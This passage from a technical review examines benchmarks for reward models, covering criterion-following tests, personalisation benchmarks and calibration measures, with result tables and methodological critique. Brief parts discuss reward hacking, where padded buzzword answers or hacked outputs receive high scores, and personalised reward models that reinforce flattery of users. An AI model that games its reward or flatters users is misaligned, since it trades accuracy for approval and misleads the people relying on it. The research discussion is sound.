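Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, extended the reversal idea from two answers to four. Each of their 1,097 instances has four answers to the same request, in styles that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation where that answer would be best. For a request to define armed robbery, one new prompt comes from somebody drafting legal documents and another from somebody explaining the crime to teenagers. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes twelve prompts per instance.

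A reward model that ignored these situations would rank the four answers in the same order every time. If there were no ties, it would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on picking the best of four.

Zhou and Li tested 24 models, none newer than late 2025. They also measured ranking consistency, the share of cases in which a model ranks all four answers in the same order across all three phrasings of a preference.

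| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each from 1 to 10 | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
| Ignores the preference (by calculation) | 50% | 25% | 100% |

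Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the published results on RewardBench 2, picked the best of four answers only 46.6% of the time here. Evidently, a model can be good at finding the correct answer without being good at finding the most suitable one. It is less clear how much room there is for improvement. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the data by hand, but there is no human score, so we don't know how often a careful reader would agree with the key. DeepSeek-V3.2's low scores in the fourth row are also partly due to the method, because scoring in whole numbers from 1 to 10 produces many ties, and a tie counts as a mistake.

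Ranking consistency means little without accuracy. As the last row shows, a model can be perfectly consistent by ignoring what the user wants. Two implicit reward models with about 55% pairwise accuracy were 56% and 59% consistent, about as high as Skywork. The measure is also strict, because swapping the two worst answers counts as a failure. Models that ranked all four answers at once received them in a random order, so some of their inconsistency may come from the shuffling rather than the new wording.

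The benchmarks differ greatly in how far a model can get without the criterion.

| Test | Without the criterion | Best score with it | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Bench | 95.0% | 95.1% | 2024 |
| PrincipleBench | 89.7% | 91.6% | 2025 |
| RABench | 67.4% | 82.5% | 2025 |
| RPR, with criteria | 50% | 98.5% | 2024 |
| RMGAP, pairs | 50% | 70.0% | 2025 |

A score of 70% on RMGAP is thus better evidence of tunability than a score of 90% on PrincipleBench. *DyCoRM* (2026), which applies the reversal idea to reward models for images, recommends that benchmarks publish the share of items on which the preference reverses. Readers could then see the difference immediately.

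### MRMBench and what a reward model represents

A reward model can fail these tests because it doesn't use the criterion, or because it doesn't represent the relevant quality of the answers. If nothing inside the model distinguishes a verbose answer from a concise one, no instruction will make it prefer concise ones. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents MRMBench, which tests whether a reward model represents such qualities.

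The last layer of a scalar reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation, h. Wang, Huo and colleagues keep h, discard the last layer, and train a simple classifier on h to predict a label, such as whether the answer is verbose. They do this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples each. If the classifier succeeds, another weighted sum of h can extract the information, so a developer could in principle tune the model by changing only its last layer.

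Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. The best average was 79.6% in the easy version, which has two labels for each quality, and 67.0% in the hard version, which has three. No model ranked high on all six qualities. The models were particularly weak on correctness, where the best score in the hard version was 51.5%.

Some of the high scores may mean very little. In the easy version, five quite different models all score exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers give nearly every answer the more common label.

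Wang, Huo and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO using each of ten reward models, and compared the reward models' MRMBench scores with the policies' win rates. The correlation was above 0.8 for each of the six qualities. But the reward models differed only in their starting model (one of two sizes) and in the amount of training data (50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs). Almost any sensible measure would rise with model size and training data, so the result is weak evidence for MRMBench in particular.

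MRMBench does not give the model a stated criterion, so it can show that a model represents a quality such as verbosity, but not that the model's scores will follow an instruction about it. A model might represent verbosity perfectly and still score the longer answer higher when instructed to favour the shorter one.

### Is this more than following instructions?

A sceptic might say that these tests just measure instruction-following. Yu and colleagues themselves compare the two, and much of the evidence fits that comparison. On RPR, the plain version of Llama 3 70B scored 72.6% and the version trained to follow instructions scored 92.5%. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, scored highest on RABench. In RMGAP, the criterion is part of the user's prompt, so a reward model only has to check whether an answer does what the prompt requires.

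Judging by a criterion also requires a model to set aside the preference it learned in training. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark of free-form criteria for text, images and other media, tests this separately. It first recorded which answer each model preferred with no criterion, then compared accuracy on items where the criterion agreed with that preference and items where it did not. Accuracy was lower on the conflicting items, by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models.

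*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from newer models. Its benchmark, TradeoffBench, can test a judge without having it read the answers. The judge instead receives a list that states, for each of five criteria, which answer is better or that they are equal. It also receives a strict rule that an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on something, the judge must say that the result is undetermined. The rule explicitly forbids counting which answer wins on more criteria.

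Six open-weight judges, run without step-by-step reasoning, were right every time one answer was better on every criterion or the two were equal. When the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases. When Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, 577 of these choices stayed the same. In all 577, the judge had chosen the answer that won on more criteria, which the rule forbade.

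With reasoning switched on, three open models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 conflicts. This part of the task does look like ordinary instruction-following, and recent models almost always get it right. They do much worse when they have to assess the answers themselves. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, had the same kind of explicit rule but still named a winner in 16 of 45 real comparisons where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted.

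### When the criteria do not settle the matter

A reward model cannot work out a rule that nobody has stated just by reasoning better. Pan and colleagues give the example of asking how to get to a university campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while Answer B is short and recommends one way. Each meets two of the four criteria. If the two criteria that A meets have weights of 0.35 each and the two that B meets have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin.

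The general test is to calculate A's lead under every weighting the instructions allow. A wins if the lead is always positive, and B wins if it is always negative. Here the lead runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so the criteria do not determine a winner. An answer key with a single winner relies on a value judgement the reward model was not given, so a model may be marked wrong even though it followed its instructions perfectly.

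Judges should object when criteria conflict and no trade-off is given, but they seldom do. In 29.8% of 400 such conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner without stating its assumptions. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes another problem, which lists of criteria cause. The verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria on the list, even though the answer stays the same.

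Stating priorities is part of the remedy. Yu and colleagues found that principles with ranked goals and structured rules gave better results on RM-Bench than looser ones. Test designers can also drop items that the criteria don't settle, or accept "undetermined" as the right response.

People can disagree even when they apply the same complete rule, because an answer that is clear to one reader may not be clear to another. Pan and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which people rate answers on several criteria and also say which they prefer overall. They applied the strict rule to each rater's own ratings, and where it gave a winner, it contradicted that rater's overall choice only 0.6% of the time. When they replaced the rater's own ratings with the average of the other raters', the rule contradicted the rater's overall choice in 28.8% of the same 2,707 comparisons. The criteria and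 the rule had not changed, but people differed over how well each answer met the criteria.

### Would users ask for these things?

Language models wrote most of the criteria in the tests whose results depend on them. GPT-4 Turbo wrote criteria for RPR under instructions to avoid pairs of direct opposites and "overly superficial" criteria such as the level of detail or simplicity. These instructions rule out a choice between a short explanation and a long one, although users surely care about length more often than about narrow criteria such as the economics of pineapple on pizza. RMGAP does include conciseness, but a language model wrote each request after seeing the answer that the request was supposed to favour, which may make the match easier to spot than in real use. Zhou and Li acknowledge that models might rank differently with requests and answers written by people.

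The source of a criterion can affect how accurately a reward model judges. *C2* (2026), which presents a method for training reward models with written criteria, reports that one model became less accurate when it judged by criteria it had generated itself. Judging by self-generated criteria differs from applying a user's instruction, but the result is a reason not to assume that a plausible criterion is a good one.

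PrincipleBench avoids the problem by using human judgements, but a reward model hardly needs the criterion to do well on it. The ideal test would combine PrincipleBench's human labels with RPR's reversals. Real users would say what they wanted, and people who wanted different things would judge the same two answers. That would cost far more than having GPT-4 Turbo write both sides.

It would also have to handle the many users who never state a criterion. RPR's scenarios are closer to how these users behave, because each describes a situation and leaves the model to infer what matters. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 90.1% with criteria to 74.8% with scenarios, while people's agreement with the labels fell only from 97% to 95%. For users who supply even less, tests such as *EVALUESTEER* (2025) and Personalized RewardBench start from the person's values and preferences.

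## The case for testing against individual users

People seldom tell a chatbot what would count as a good answer. Someone who asks "Should I believe in God?" does not usually add that God is unimportant to them, or that they like long, tentative answers. A reward model that judges answers for this person has to infer the criterion from a profile or past behaviour. On this view, a test that supplies the criterion leaves out the hardest part of the task.

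Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, doubt that users could fill the gap themselves, because most people are poor at writing prompts and may not know their own preferences well enough to describe them. Picking the better of two answers takes less effort, so the team proposes learning a person's preferences from their past choices.

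Stating the criterion in a test removes the error that Pitis and colleagues attribute to inferring the wrong one. Testing against individual users reintroduces that error, but it also makes the correct answers less certain. Anyone can check whether an answer avoids jargon, but only the user knows which answer they prefer. Test designers have to record users' real choices, which are scarce and noisy, or predict those choices from something else they know about the person.

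### EVALUESTEER

*EVALUESTEER* predicts choices from survey answers. Its users come from the World Values Survey, which has asked about 94,000 people in more than 90 countries about religion, family, politics and trust. The team chose 18 respondents with very different outlooks and rewrote each person's answers as about 200 plain statements, such as "I trust people of another religion". It then combined each respondent with all 16 mixes of four style preferences (long or short answers, difficult or easy language, a confident or tentative manner, and a warm or cold tone), which produced 288 simulated users.

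The 24 conversations start from real prompts in PRISM, a dataset for which people around the world talked to language models and rated the answers. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each prompt, taking opposite sides on a survey statement, and then rewrote them in contrasting styles. Each conversation gives six comparisons for each style trait, for a total of 165,888 comparisons (288 users × 24 conversations × 4 traits × 6 comparisons). These are less varied than the total suggests, because they all come from only 24 pairs of opposed stances.

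In four of the six comparisons, the answers take different stances, and the right one matches the user's values. In the other two, both answers take the same stance, and the right one matches the user's preferred style.

The team tested six models from 2025 or earlier. The best one's accuracy rose from 42% with no profile to about 75% with the full profile. When a model received only the one or two relevant facts, accuracy was above 99%.

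A question about God shows why the full profile is harder. One user's profile said that God is not important in their life, but also that children should learn religious faith at home. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1-Mini chose an answer about the comfort faith can give. With reasoning, it found the statement about God and chose the answer that mentioned secular sources of meaning, the correct one according to the answer key. Reasoning raised this model's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile contained values. It did not help Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini ran with its built-in thinking switched off.

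### The gap between 75% and 99%

The 99% score is partly a result of how the conversations were selected. The team kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 always chose the right answer when it saw just the relevant facts, so a near-perfect score under those conditions was guaranteed for GPT-4.1 and likely for similar models. The filter is still useful for checking that the two answers differ in the intended way. But GPT-4.1 is not among the six models tested with full profiles, and some of the 25-point gap may exist because those six are weaker.

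The six comparisons determine what a model could score by using only part of the profile, assuming that values take priority when the two conflict and that the model guesses when it has no relevant information.

| What the model uses | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Only the four style statements | 67% |
| Only the value statements | 83% |
| Both, with values first | 100% |

The best model's score of 75% is therefore lower than it could get from the values alone. The two scalar reward models, both from the Skywork family, scored only about 59% and 63%, which is less than they could have scored without reading any of the 200 value statements.

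The models also had their own leanings when given no user profile. They preferred answers that treat God as unimportant and show little national pride or respect for authority, while their preferences on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people varied. On the survey's map of values, this puts them among the secular and self-expressive respondents, who make up 29% of the total. The opposite group, which is traditional and puts economic and physical security first, is the largest at 41%. These leanings had little effect on accuracy, which was only 1 or 2 points higher for secular users. Five of the six models also preferred longer answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred shorter ones.

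When one answer had the right stance and the other had the right style, and the instructions set no priority, the models favored style far more often, by an average margin of 33 percentage points. The imbalance persisted when the team cut the profile to four value statements and four style statements, so the length of the value list does not seem to explain it. The models were not clearly wrong, because the instructions did not rank values above style, and under the rule that Pan and colleagues used, the right verdict would be "undetermined". A developer would still want to know that a reward model may favor an answer with the right tone over one that matches the user's convictions.

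Three annotators checked 200 of the answers and accepted 98.6% of their ratings for stance, style and relevance. This confirms that the answers express what GPT-4o was supposed to put in them, but not that the survey respondents would have chosen them, because no respondent saw them. *EVALUESTEER* acknowledges that people's real preferences are sometimes inconsistent with their stated values. A person who does not care about God might still prefer a respectful account of faith to a list of hobbies that could replace it.

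### PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues instead built their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from real choices. These come from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one. Most of these votes are useless for testing against individual users, so the team filtered them in three ways.

- It kept only people with at least five preference pairs.
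- GPT-4o-mini removed questions on which reasonable users would not disagree, such as many of those about software errors. On a hand-labelled sample, it was right 83% of the time.
- Five language models judged each remaining pair in both orders, and the team dropped the pairs on which all five agreed.

After filtering, 131 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users remained, with 1,338 preference pairs. PRISM added 723 people and 16,705 pairs. The reward model is given the first 70% of each person's conversations as history and has to predict their choices in the rest. A typical Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, so the model has about five to learn from and two to predict.

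SynthesizeMe is the team's own method for using such a short history. A language model guesses why the user made each choice, and the method keeps the guesses that help predict the user's other choices. It turns these into a short description of the user, called a persona, and adds a few of the user's past choices as examples. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
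|---|---|---|
| Judge, no information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with the user's demographic details | – | 53.9% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no information about the user | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The history clearly helps the judge, and on PRISM it helps more than demographic details do. On Chatbot Arena, each additional past choice raised accuracy by about 0.8 points. The personas are rough. When GPT-4o-mini compared them with what PRISM participants had written about their wishes, it rated 56% of them a strong match for the right person's statement and 46 to 47% a strong match for a random person's.

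But the fourth row matters most, because it shows that a reward model that has no information about the individual, and has learned only what visitors to these sites tend to like, beats the personalised judge by 9.5 points on Chatbot Arena. Adding the persona to that model raises its score by less than a point, well within the margin of error. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method mainly for judges that a developer cannot fine-tune.

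The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five models used in the last filter, which removed the pairs that all five got right. The fine-tuned model was not one of the five, so the filter removed fewer of the pairs it found easy. The fine-tuned model also trained on thousands of other people's choices from the same sites, data that a developer with a new product would not have.

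Nobody knows what a perfect model would score. Testing against individuals avoids the disagreement between raters that limits accuracy on older test sets, but the same person may choose differently between two acceptable answers from one day to the next. Unless the same people judge some pairs twice, we can't tell whether 64% on PRISM is a poor result or nearly the best possible.

### How Personalized RewardBench is built

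Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed *Personalized RewardBench*, a similarly named benchmark, to have a more reliable answer key. They started from LaMP-QA, a collection of questions that people had posted, along with each person's earlier posts. Each question comes with a list of about five points that its author wanted the answer to cover. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture.

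*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) notes that each user in LaMP-QA has a history but no preference labels. The list of points therefore stands in for the user's judgement. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers of up to 100 words to each question, with access to the user's earlier posts. The prompt for the chosen answer presented the list as points the user expected to see, while the prompt for the rejected answer presented the same list as points to avoid.

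Five annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote the ones the annotators criticised. The table shows the range of average ratings across the three domains.

| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Coverage of the user's points | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

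The chosen and rejected answers differ by far the most in their ratings on the user's own points. But the rejected answers also score lower on every general quality in every domain, by between 0.27 and 0.67 points, so the ratings do not quite support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the user. These gaps in general quality are small, but a reward model with no information about the user can use them to favour the chosen answer.

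The example that Ma and colleagues print shows where the gaps come from. A doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The chosen answer recommends an open conversation with the supervisor and suggests a change of method to propose. The rejected answer advises the student to move towards newer interests but never says whether to tell the supervisor, because "Communication with Supervisor" was on the list of points Gemini-3-Flash had to avoid. Almost any student would prefer the chosen answer, whatever their history.

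### What a score of 75.94% means

The highest score for any domain in Ma and colleagues' main results is 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions. They take this as evidence that current reward models struggle with personalisation, but no off-the-shelf reward model received the user's profile in these results. The table adds two comparisons from the appendices: a simple classifier that sees only common words such as "the" and "but", and Gemini-3-Flash with the user's list of points.

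| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2-7B, a scalar model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Classifier that sees only common words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash with the user's points | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

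Ma and colleagues left the profile out because ordinary reward models have learned to score a prompt and an answer, and extra material about the user interferes with this scoring. That is a fair reason, but leaving the profile out changes what the test measures. Without it, a model cannot adapt to the user, so its accuracy shows how often the answer written for this user is also the one it would score highest for anybody.

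If the answers differed only in personal fit, a model without the profile should score about 50%, as models without the context do on the Reasonable Preference Reversal data. If the model can instead pick the right answer in some pairs without knowing the user, and guesses on the rest, a score of 75% means that it could do so for half of the pairs. A higher score without the profile would weaken the benchmark, because even fewer of the pairs would depend on the user.

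Ma and colleagues accept part of this. They attribute the above-chance scores to overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general, with the supervisor question as their example. They consider this overlap realistic. The gap of more than 20 points below the last row then reflects the part of a user's preferences that is personal, which a model cannot recover without knowing the user.

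The last row weakens that argument because Gemini-3-Flash received the same list from which it had written both answers. Its near-perfect score shows that the labels fit the lists, much as the 99% for *EVALUESTEER* shows that the answers fit the survey statements. It doesn't show what a good reader of the profile could achieve. A user's ten earlier posts may contain no sign of what they want for a particular question, so it may be impossible to work out the list from them.

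Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in the first row, which may also have given it an advantage. It might be unusually good at noticing when one of its own answers avoids something, though it cannot simply have favoured its own writing, since both answers were its own. The size of any advantage is hard to judge. In the main results, it led the next-best model by more than 4 points on arts and on lifestyle, but by only half a point on society.

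### Stylistic shortcuts

An answer written to avoid certain points might also differ in style, and a reward model could detect that difference. Ma and colleagues tested this in three ways. They compared wording and found that the two answers to a question share much of their vocabulary, while the chosen answers overlap with the user's list 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as the rejected ones. They trained simple classifiers on style alone, using either the frequency of 150 common words or five measures such as sentence length and punctuation. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy, so they conclude that style does not reliably separate the answers. Finally, they paraphrased the answers to see whether the reward models would stay as accurate.

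On arts questions, the classifier based on common words scored 65.0%, close to GPT-5.1's 65.5%, which shows that the two kinds of answer differ in style by enough to matter. Because the classifier was trained on other pairs from the benchmark and the reward models were not, the similar scores do not show that GPT-5.1 relied on style.

The paraphrase test is better evidence for the benchmark. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrote every answer in different words, the accuracy of six scalar models changed by at most 2.1 points, so the models were probably responding to content. (The starting figures are puzzling, though, because Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 62.0% before the rewriting but 68.5% in the main results.) A paraphrase also keeps an answer's general faults, such as ignoring the supervisor.

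### From a history to a list of criteria

Adding the user's earlier posts to the input made reward models less accurate. The posts concern other questions, so a model has to work out what they imply about the current one, and the models tested could not do that unaided.

Ma and colleagues then trained a separate language model, which they call a planner, on the LaMP-QA training set of about 24,000 questions. The planner reads the question and the user's earlier posts and lists the points that the user probably wants. The reward model receives this list instead of the posts. Its accuracy recovered to the level without a profile and often rose above it.

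For a developer, this is probably the most useful result in the paper. It suggests that a reward model can use a user's history once it has been turned into stated criteria, as in the previous section's tests. But it is weaker evidence that the history matters, because the planner also receives the question. After training on 24,000 examples, it may be able to predict what people who ask about supervisors generally want to hear about. Ma and colleagues don't report a comparison with a planner trained on the questions without the posts, which would show how much of the gain comes from the user's history.

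Their results for fine-tuned models are just as mixed. The team trained five kinds of personalised reward model on data from Chatbot Arena, with and without a persona summary. The summary improved accuracy in 12 of 15 cases for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, but in only five of 15 for models built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The best fine-tuned model in every domain was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on the 3B version, without the summary. Even without the summary, this model received some information about the user, so the comparison measures the value of a summary more than the value of having information about the user.

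Unlike the Reasonable Preference Reversal data, a benchmark with one user per question also cannot test for reversals. In Personalized RewardBench, the rejected answer is never right for any user. Ma and colleagues claim that the benchmark's scores still predict how well a reward model guides a policy, which a later section examines.

### URM-Bench and other recent tests

Most research on personalised reward models still uses simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its new training method on three datasets that it describes as widely used. In two of them, each simulated user cares about different qualities of an answer. In the third, PersonalLLM, each user is a different mixture of existing reward models. Good results on these datasets show that a method can recover programmed preferences, which may not resemble those of real users.

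*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) again uses real users' choices, this time to test current models. Its reward model test, URM-Bench, contains 800 preference pairs from the logs of a popular Chinese AI assistant. The pairs come from users who chose between two answers or asked for a new answer to the same question. Each user's profile consists of seven coarse facts: age group, region, education, stage of life, price class of their device, how heavily they use AI, and how readily they give likes and dislikes.

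The team sorted the pairs by why the preferred answer was better, with 200 pairs for each reason. The table compares the average of 18 general-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with a reward model the team trained on choices from logs and with ten human annotators.

| Why the preferred answer was better | 18 judges, no profile | 18 judges, profile | Trained model, no profile | Trained model, profile | People |
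|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the user's current state | 69.4% | 68.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Inferred the underlying need | 62.6% | 60.6% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Matched the preferred style | 53.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| Respected long-term preferences | 59.0% | 60.4% | 78.5% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

The profile helped almost entirely with style, where all 19 models improved. For the user's current state and underlying need, it made the general-purpose judges slightly worse on average. As on PersonalRewardBench, training on choices from the same source mattered more than information about the individual. Over all 800 pairs, the trained model scored 76.9% without any profile, and the best general-purpose judge scored 65.3%. The profile raised the trained model's score to 81.9%, close to people's 82.7%.

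The human results cast some doubt on whether a reward model needs to know the user to judge style. As Hong and colleagues describe the review, the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, without the profile. They still identified the preferred style in 81% of cases, while the judges without a profile did little better than guessing. Either the conversation contained enough clues, or most people would have preferred the same answer. Some of the apparent gain from personal information may therefore come from partly making up for the judges' poor reading of the conversation.

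More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy either. Hong and colleagues ran four judges with the profile at low and high thinking effort. With high effort, DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.0%, but the other three judges became less accurate, including GPT-5.5, which fell from 64.6% to 61.8%.

The same team ran a control with scrambled profiles, which every test with profiles could adopt. An assistant answered the same questions with and without the user's profile, and the trained reward model compared the two answers. The reward model preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it was not given the profile, and in 54.8% when it was. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that 7.7-point shift. So 4.4 points depended on having the right profile, and the other 3.3 came from having any profile at all. An evaluator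 who only compared accuracy with and without a profile would have attributed the whole shift to personalisation.

### When the user prefers the worse answer

Better data would not remove one objection to this approach. Ryan and colleagues warn that a system fitted to one person's preferences will learn what that person most wants to hear, which worsens the known tendency of language models to flatter their users. They advise developers to combine personalised reward models with separate checks that enforce fixed ethical rules.

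Users' real choices are sometimes bad. If a user once preferred a flattering answer to a correct one, PersonalRewardBench credits a model for predicting that choice, unless the last filter happened to remove the pair. This is appropriate if the model is meant to forecast the user's choices, but it may not be if its scores will train a policy. *EVALUESTEER* and Personalized RewardBench largely avoid the problem by making both answers acceptable, but this also means that neither can detect a reward model that would accept a falsehood because its user likes it.

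## The case for testing whether a model's confidence can be trusted

A reward model scores every answer, even when its training gives it no basis for judging, and none of the tests described so far requires it to indicate when a score is a guess. Many researchers think a reward model should also report its confidence in each score, and that a test should grade that confidence along with the score.

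*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a reward model doesn't report its uncertainty. A policy writes four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A short, useful answer scores 8. A long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20 because the reward model scores such an unusual answer inaccurately, and the number alone doesn't show that it is less reliable than the 8. The four scores average 9. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, grades each answer by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. The padded answer gets +1.66 and the useful one −0.15, so training makes the useful answer less likely.

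### Gleave and Irving's ensembles

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) was an early attempt to measure this kind of uncertainty. Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble, a group of models for the same task that should agree where the data make the answer clear and disagree otherwise. Each model began as a copy of one pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialized final layer, and learned from a random half of about 93,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

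The predicted probabilities were well calibrated. A model with 417 million parameters agreed with only 62% of the test labels, but its confidence roughly matched how often it was right. Calibration improved with larger models and more data.

The disagreement between members was much less informative. If it marked the pairs that the ensemble had yet to learn about, a developer could save money by having people label those pairs first. Gleave and Irving tried this with 4,096 labels, choosing each pair from 16 drawn at random. One method chose the pair with a prediction nearest to 50%, and another chose the pair on which the members disagreed most. Neither did significantly better than choosing at random. It is easy to explain why the 50% rule failed, since raters may be divided on such a pair, and one more label then teaches the model little. Choosing by disagreement should have avoided that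 problem.

Gleave and Irving needed pairs with known probabilities to find out what went wrong, so they trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and drew artificial labels from them. They then trained ensembles on some of these labels and compared each ensemble's disagreement about a pair with its actual error. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if more disagreement always meant more error, was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Many of the ensemble's errors were therefore on pairs where its members agreed.

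Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports this explanation. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately were more diverse and generalized better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. But even they were not diverse enough, and in many cases of reward hacking every member gave the bad answer a high score. Gleave and Irving thought that an ensemble with thousands of members might be enough. Training thousands of full models is impractical, so most later methods vary only a small part of one model.

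### Expected calibration error

Calibration of the predicted probabilities is easier to test than epistemic uncertainty, because it requires only predictions and labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, explains that calibration matters because the scores behind these probabilities become the reward in training. It also reports significant failures once training pushed the scores much higher, so good calibration on ordinary answers may not hold at those scores.

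The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into bins, such as 60 to 70% and 70 to 80%, and computes

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |freq(B) − conf(B)|,

where the sum runs over the bins, |B| is the number of predictions in a bin, n is the total number, conf(B) is the average predicted probability in the bin, and freq(B) is how often the predicted outcome occurred. Suppose that a model gives its favoured answer a 90% chance in 60 pairs and is right in 48 of them, or 80%. In 40 other pairs, it gives its favourite a 60% chance and is right in 24, or 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

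*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) recommends symmetrizing the test set, which means entering each preference pair twice, once in each order, with a label of 1 when the answer the rater chose comes first and 0 when it comes second. If a tester collected only the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen answers, every outcome would be a win by definition, and a prediction of 70% would always count as 30 points too low.

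On a symmetrized set, half the labels are 1 and half are 0, so a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero. A more accurate model can also have an ECE of zero. The table compares three invented models on 100 pairs, with ties counted as half right.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 50% for every pair | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Gives its favourite 80% in every pair and is right in 80 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
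| Is certain and right in 60 pairs, and predicts 50% in the other 40 | 80% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Only the last model's confidence helps to find its mistakes, and ECE doesn't reflect that. The Brier score and cross-entropy do reflect it, and Fang and colleagues report both alongside accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and cross-entropy is the average Bradley-Terry training loss. Lower is better for both, and the expected score is best when the model predicts the true probability. Fang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models trained only on the majority's choice tended to do worse on these measures even though their accuracy rose moderately.

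A developer can even lower ECE by damaging the training data. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. The resulting reward model had an ECE of 0.086 on RewardBench, compared with 0.183 without the swaps. Models trained on the damaged data kept 93 to 95% of their accuracy on held-out pairs. The false labels mostly moved predictions towards 50% without changing which answer scored higher, and this happened to correct the model's overconfidence.

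Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose that half of the test pairs are about code and half are ordinary chat, and that a model assigns an 80% chance that its higher-scored response is the better one in every pair. If it is right on all of the code pairs and 60% of the chat pairs, its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is too low for code and too high for chat.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of existing reward models on RewardBench 2, excluding the Ties domain. They converted the scores of the four answers to each prompt into probabilities of being the best. (Their appendix divides each score by the sum of all four, which makes sense only if the scores have first been exponentiated.) Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate. ECE was most closely associated with results on Focus and Safety,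 and least closely with results on mathematics and precise instruction following, perhaps because a tiny slip can make an otherwise good solution wrong. The association was strong but imperfect, so ECE seems to add some information beyond accuracy. It still has to be read alongside accuracy, because even a model that gives each of the four answers a 25% chance has an ECE of zero.

### Four ways to put an interval around a reward

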